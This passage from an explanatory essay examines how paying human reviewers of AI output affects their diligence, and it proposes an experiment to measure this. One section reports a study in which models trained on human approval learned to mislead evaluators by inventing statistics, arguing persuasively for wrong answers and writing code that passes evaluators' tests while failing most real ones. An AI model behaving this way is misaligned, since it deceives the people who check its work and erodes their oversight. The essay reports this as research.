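People in the targeted-bonus group still earned 3 pence for each correct answer on the photographs without a bonus, half of what the baseline group earned. Their accuracy held up despite the lower pay, which is mildly reassuring. But with 60 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of a few percentage points. Holstein and colleagues measured mental workload but not intrinsic motivation, and did not ask people to continue after the bonus ended.

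The other teams did not fill this gap. Beck and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI and recorded how long people took, but their evidence about intrinsic motivation comes from messages a few workers chose to send. Jain and colleagues tried to strengthen intrinsic motivation by explaining to all their workers why fact-checking matters. The explanation may have protected workers against any harm from the bonus, but testing this would require an experiment that gave it to only some of them.

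The maze experiment comes closest to withdrawing a reward, because half of its participants went from 50 cents per maze to 1 cent. If the larger payment had weakened their motivation, these participants should have accepted more wrong answers at 1 cent than people who started at 1 cent. That comparison would be a rough test, since people in the second half of a session are also more practised and more tired. The experiment also can't show whether people would have done better with no payment per maze, because everyone earned at least 1 cent. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, so being paid 1 cent could have weakened their motivation, and 50 cents could have been enough to make up for it.

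The AI was also wrong more often in these experiments than in most review work. The error rate was 57% on the tables that Beck and colleagues scored, about 50% in the photograph experiment, 40% on the Gemini sentences and 25% on the law, medicine and Lojban questions. At these rates, people don't need much vigilance, and each check has a good chance of changing the result. The earlier calculations suggest that accuracy pay is most likely to backfire when errors are rare, but no experiment described here tested a bonus at an error rate near 2%.

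Most of the participants were also people who do short online tasks for money. They may have started with a weaker sense of duty than a radiologist has, and so had less of it to lose, although the workers who wrote to Beck and colleagues show that some do care.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI help. Researchers mentioned both a base payment and a bonus in 47 of the studies, and only a base payment in 41. Most gave no reason for the amount. Comparing results across these studies shows little about the effect of pay, because the tasks differ too. If researchers offered the bonus to a random half of their participants, each study would also be a small test of the bonus's effect.

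### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would follow reviewers before, during and after a bonus, with errors about as rare as they are at work. If the AI is wrong on 2% of its outputs, the researchers could plant errors in another 2%, using real mistakes that experts have already corrected. Each reviewer would check 2,500 outputs per phase, including about 50 with planted errors. All reviewers would know that some errors are planted and would get the same feedback. To keep them from flagging everything, a catch would count only if the reviewer also supplied the right answer.

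In the first phase, all reviewers earn a flat wage. This shows how careful they are before any bonus. In the second, the researchers assign them at random to one of four kinds of pay:

- the same flat wage as before
- the flat wage plus 10 cents for each planted error caught
- the flat wage plus $6 for each planted error caught
- a higher flat wage, which adds about as much as a careful reviewer would earn from the $6 bounty, or $270

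In the third phase, everyone returns to the original wage. The researchers announce this at the start.

In the running example, the $6 bounty is large enough to cover the effort of checking, and the 10-cent bounty is far too small. The higher wage helps separate crowding out from disappointment over lost income, because reviewers on it lose about the same income but were never paid for finding errors. If only the former bounty groups become less careful, lost income is probably not the reason.

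The table shows two sets of possible results, using invented numbers. In both, reviewers catch half of the planted errors in the first phase.

| Pay in the second phase | Second phase, with lasting crowding out | Third phase, with lasting crowding out | Second phase, without crowding out | Third phase, without crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same flat wage | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10-cent bounty | 42% | 42% | 51% | 50% |
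| $6 bounty | 70% | 42% | 80% | 50% |
| Higher flat wage | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An employer who saw only that the $6 bounty raised the catch rate from 50% to 70% would call it a success. The loss of motivation would show up in the third phase, or in the second phase of the 10-cent group, where the payment is too small to offset it much. If crowding out were only temporary, the 10-cent group's catch rate would drop to 42% and then recover to 50%. An experiment without that group could miss temporary crowding out.

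Researchers would also need to count false alarms. They could ask reviewers in every phase how much they care about getting the work right. The answers can be unreliable, so a behavioural measure would help too. For example, reviewers could choose to recheck finished work for no extra pay, much as Deci's students could continue with their puzzles during the break.

Such an experiment would need about 60 reviewers per group to reliably detect a fall of five percentage points in the catch rate. This assumes that reviewers' long-run catch rates typically differ by about 15 percentage points, and that the researchers compare each reviewer's results with their own from the first phase. Without that comparison, they would need about 170 per group. At 30 seconds per output, each reviewer would work for about 62 hours, and the four groups together for about 15,000 hours. This much reviewing is expensive,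 but a company with hundreds of reviewers already pays for far more hours and would mainly have to vary how it pays for them.

Researchers would learn the most by running the experiment with both online annotators and professionals, since professionals probably have a stronger sense of duty to lose. A bounty for planted errors may be impractical in a hospital, but accuracy pay on practice cases would be easier to arrange. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) describes pay rules that could be adapted for this. Medical students chose treatments for hypothetical patients, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Some received a flat 3 yuan per case. Others received 6 yuan for choosing only the correct option, 4.5 for two options that included it, 1.5 for a single wrong choice and nothing for two wrong ones. Researchers could then give the students on accuracy pay more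 cases at the flat rate and see whether they were still as careful as students who had received the flat rate throughout.

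## What changes when the reviewed system learns

In the experiments described so far, the AI stayed the same whatever the reviewers decided. But many developers train their models on reviewers' verdicts, so a review also affects the model's later answers. A fixed program, such as a simple spellchecker, repeats its mistakes until someone rewrites it. A colleague learns from corrections, but may resent them or help the reviewer in return. A learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data, can improve with correction as a colleague does, though reviewers may not feel they owe it anything. This could change both why people check carefully and how careful checking affects their pay.

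### Checking a person's work and a machine's

People have social reasons to review a colleague's work carefully, because the colleague depends on them and may later review their work. They also have a reason to be lenient, because pointing out mistakes can embarrass a coworker. Researchers can test whether reviewers treat a machine's work differently by showing everyone the same work and changing only who they say produced it.

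In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each worker saw only one kind of label.

| Label on the comments | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
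| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label, so people who thought they were reading AI were better at telling good arguments from bad ones, not just harsher. But they did no better than people who saw no label, so the AI label doesn't seem to have made anyone more careful than usual. The human labels made people less careful, and those workers also spent about six seconds less on each comment. The commenters were strangers with blurred names, so trust is a more likely explanation than politeness. Everyone earned the same flat fee, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus would have changed the result.

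A reviewer's general opinion of AI may also affect how many errors they catch. In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did. The researchers did not assign those attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain why they caught more errors.

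Evidence that people spare a human author's feelings is weaker. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three research abstracts each. One of each person's abstracts was chosen at random, and they could earn another $15 if reviewers accepted it. People changed an average of 310 characters in human-written abstracts when they did not know the source, and 248 when they did. For AI-written abstracts, the averages were 245 and 210. Only the drop for human-written abstracts was statistically significant, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that naming the source acts mainly as a social signal.

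However, the two drops, of 62 and 35 characters, are too similar to show that people treated human authors differently. If the label had the same effect on both kinds of abstract, chance would produce a gap this large about half the time. The test also counted each abstract separately although every person edited three, which probably makes the 62-character drop look more certain than it is. Lighter edits are not necessarily worse. Reviewers accepted about 73% of the human-written abstracts whether or not the editors knew their source.

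### Reciprocity and a sense of purpose

Economic games measure reciprocity, the wish to repay good treatment, more directly. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when they faced an AI instead of a person. But in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, participants in Japan cooperated as much with AI agents as with people, while Americans cooperated less with the AI agents. In the experiments in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, which involved 1,152 students in China, the AI's disadvantage disappeared when it played fairly, but not when it played selfishly or altruistically.

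These games involve sharing money, whereas careful review of AI output benefits the people who rely on that output, not the AI. A radiologist, for example, owes the patient a correct report whether a person or a program drafted it. So the loss of reciprocity probably matters most where reviewers have no patient or customer in mind, as in anonymous data labelling.

AI authorship may also make a reviewer's own contribution seem less worthwhile. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI software had. At the end, everyone could suggest their own slogan, and about 26% did, according to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*. Attributing the slogans to AI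 lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points and made the task seem slightly less meaningful.

The drop in suggestions came mainly from the Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label increased people's effort on a later reading task. Offering a new slogan is different from finding faults in an existing one, so both results are only indirect evidence about reviewers. If AI authorship does weaken the wish to contribute, it does so before anyone offers a bonus, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, so the bonus has less motivation to crowd out.

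*Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025) is a registered trial that will measure intrinsic motivation more directly. The planned 900 participants will design a book cover with either another person or ChatGPT, then choose between a similar creative task and a repetitive one. The trial is due to end in 2029, and its registration gives no results. It concerns working alongside AI, not checking its output.

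*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers review code changes written by AI agents and by people in their everyday work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written changes. The comparable share for human-written changes was 21.5%. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted agent-written changes had received no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen close to the 14% for human-written changes.

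*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This comparison doesn't isolate reviewers' motivation, because AI agents and people write different code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or worse code.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also used a language model to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. Developers complained that the heavy load of AI code wore them down, and that reviewing code was draining when nobody could explain why it was written that way. A colleague can explain their code and may learn from the conversation. These are opinions, many from vocal early adopters, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how reviewers' approval decisions differ between human and AI authors.

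### Training a possible replacement

Reviewers who correct a model that learns from them may be training it to work without them. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 full-time US workers one of two short videos about AI at work. Both described the same abilities, but only one explained that AI can acquire them from recordings of people doing their jobs. Workers who saw that version scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge with their employer, for example by documenting their work or recording a demonstration.

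They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitoring, but that difference was not statistically significant. Most of these answers were about intentions. When Cullen and colleagues asked permission to train an AI on the workers' actual survey answers, the video reduced agreement by only about 3%.

In one model of this problem, a firm employs workers in two periods and can use what they reveal in the first to build an AI. The AI weakens the workers' bargaining position in the second period because the firm can still produce something without them. Workers who expect this withhold knowledge in the first period. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who train an AI version of themselves. The conflict is smallest when a non-expert can easily judge the output and a person can do little to improve it. Neither condition holds in much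 expert review, because the employer needs the reviewer to judge and correct the output.

Knowing that an AI will learn from them can also make people try harder. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Their university, WashU, reports that people who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money, and continued to do so after learning that their choices no longer trained it.

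Reviewers of a model that learns might therefore want to teach it well, a motive that reviewers of a fixed program lack. A bounty could crowd out that motive, or strengthen it by showing that corrections matter, but Treiman and colleagues did not test either. The motive also has a drawback, because people who want an AI to behave in a certain way may mark an accurate but unwelcome answer as wrong.

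### When catching errors lowers later pay

Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. A careful reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. After each round, the developer trains the model on the corrections, which reduces each kind of error in the next 1,000 outputs by the share the reviewer caught. As in the running example, checking every output takes $100 worth of effort.

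| Round | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors caught | Catch rate | Bounty needed to cover the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 60% | $8.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37.5% | $33.33 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 31% | $64.10 |

The reviewer is equally careful in all three rounds. The catch rate falls by almost half because training removes the easy errors first. If the program did not learn, the reviewer would keep catching about 12 errors per round. An employer who introduced a bounty in the first round could mistake the drop for crowding out. Planting the same mix of obvious and subtle errors in every round would show that the reviewer's performance had not changed.

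In this example, the model's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, largely thanks to the reviewer. But if the bounty stays at $8.33, the reviewer's income falls from $100 to $25 and then to $13. Reviewers might resent this as a penalty for good work. Finding fewer errors could also discourage them, as cognitive evaluation theory predicts. An employer could counter this by telling reviewers which errors have disappeared because of their corrections. These effects on motivation are theoretical, and no experiment described here measured them.

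Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. When factory workers paid per item work faster, their employer may cut the rate or raise the quota, so they learn to work more slowly. Reviewers might likewise leave errors unreported to protect their future income. Whether they would earn more by doing so depends on what happens to the bounty.

If the bounty stays the same, a reviewer in this example gains nothing by withholding errors. A reviewer who reports none in the first round will find all 20 kinds of mistake still there in the second and can collect 12 bounties then. Reporting errors immediately earns the same 12 bounties sooner, with the chance of another three in the second round.

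Raising the bounty reverses this. Suppose the employer pays $8.33 in the first round and $33.33 in the second, to make up for the expected fall in errors. An honest reviewer earns $100 in each round, or $200 in total. A reviewer who reports nothing at first earns 12 bounties of $33.33 in the second round, or $400. An employer who takes a lack of reports as a sign that the AI has improved could raise the bounty without noticing the mistake. The employer creates the ratchet effect here by paying more when errors seem to have fallen, whereas in a factory it comes from paying less after good work.

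In a large team, a reviewer gains little by not reporting errors, because others will report the same kinds of error and the model will stop making them anyway. Planting errors at a steady rate also helps, because it keeps earnings stable and exposes anyone who stays quiet. The comparison with factory work is an inference, since Cullen and colleagues asked about sharing knowledge, not reporting errors.

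### How pay gets into the training data

A badly designed payment leads reviewers to make bad decisions about the outputs they check. If the system is a learned model rather than a fixed program, those decisions can also become training data for the next version. Suppose reviewers are paid for matching the AI and therefore accept all 1,000 outputs in the original running example, including 20 wrong answers. The developer then trains on those 20 answers as if they were correct. Unlike random slips, these mistakes all repeat what the model already tends to do, so training on them strengthens that tendency.

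Matching other reviewers has the same result if everyone copies the AI. Beck and colleagues warn that mistakes people accept in this way become embedded in the next generation of models and may spread across applications. Their experiment supports the claim that people accept wrong suggestions, but it did not include a training step, so it did not test whether those mistakes carry over into later models.

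A bounty with no charge for false alarms causes the opposite problem. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct outputs, or about 10. The bounty leads the same reviewer to flag outputs on weaker evidence, which raises the catches to 19 and the false alarms to 98. The share of flags that are wrong rises from 35% to 84%. Training the model to avoid every flagged answer would then push it away from 98 correct answers to fix 19 wrong ones.

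The employer can prevent this by training only on flags that an expert has confirmed, and it may need that confirmation anyway before paying the bounties. This doesn't catch the errors reviewers missed, so an expert would also have to check a sample of the accepted outputs.

Even paying for accuracy can distort the data. A reviewer who thinks there is a 40% chance that an answer is wrong earns the most, on average, by accepting it. The model then learns from that answer as if the reviewer had no doubts. Asking reviewers how confident they are would preserve this information, as long as their pay doesn't reward exaggeration. These examples are calculations, not measurements of what happened to a real model when its reviewers' pay changed.

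### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

A related danger is that training a model to win approval can make its errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The study used small language models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs.

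The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests. Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

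| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but they became more persuasive, for instance by inventing statistics or arguing more consistently for a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for first, much as training removes the obvious errors in the illustration above. In one case, a faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

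Lower effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Crowding out can't explain it either, because the pay rules didn't change. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. On programs, they earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one. The clearest measured difference between a learned model and a fixed program is that reviewers of a learned model can be just as diligent as before and still miss more, because the errors have changed.

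The experiment doesn't show that paying reviewers badly causes this, because Wen and colleagues did not compare ways of paying people, and they trained the models on automatic stand-ins for human judgment rather than on the evaluators' verdicts. But when they trained models on whether answers were correct, the wrong answers misled people far less often. That suggests the quality of the verdicts matters, and reviewers' pay could affect that quality.

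Later work also suggests that fluent AI output discourages close checking, though it doesn't repeat the comparison before and after training. When Hazra and colleagues did not reveal the source of abstracts, people edited the AI-written ones less and rated them as more readable. Participants with doctorates, however, made larger changes to the AI's text. Reviewers accepted the two kinds of abstract at similar rates, but they were more likely to accept abstracts that people had edited more, so lighter editing may have reduced the AI-written abstracts' chances of acceptance. In the articles and threads that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues analysed, developers said that polished AI code made reviewers less vigilant, but that sceptical reviewers read it more closely.

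If wrong answers become more convincing, reviewers also become more expensive to motivate. In the first row of the table, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 34.9%. If the error rate stays at 2% and each check takes 10 cents' worth of effort, that drop would raise the smallest accuracy reward or error bounty that makes checking worthwhile from $8.47 to $14.33. The larger payment would restore the incentive to check, but reviewers might also need more time or better tools to catch as many errors as before.
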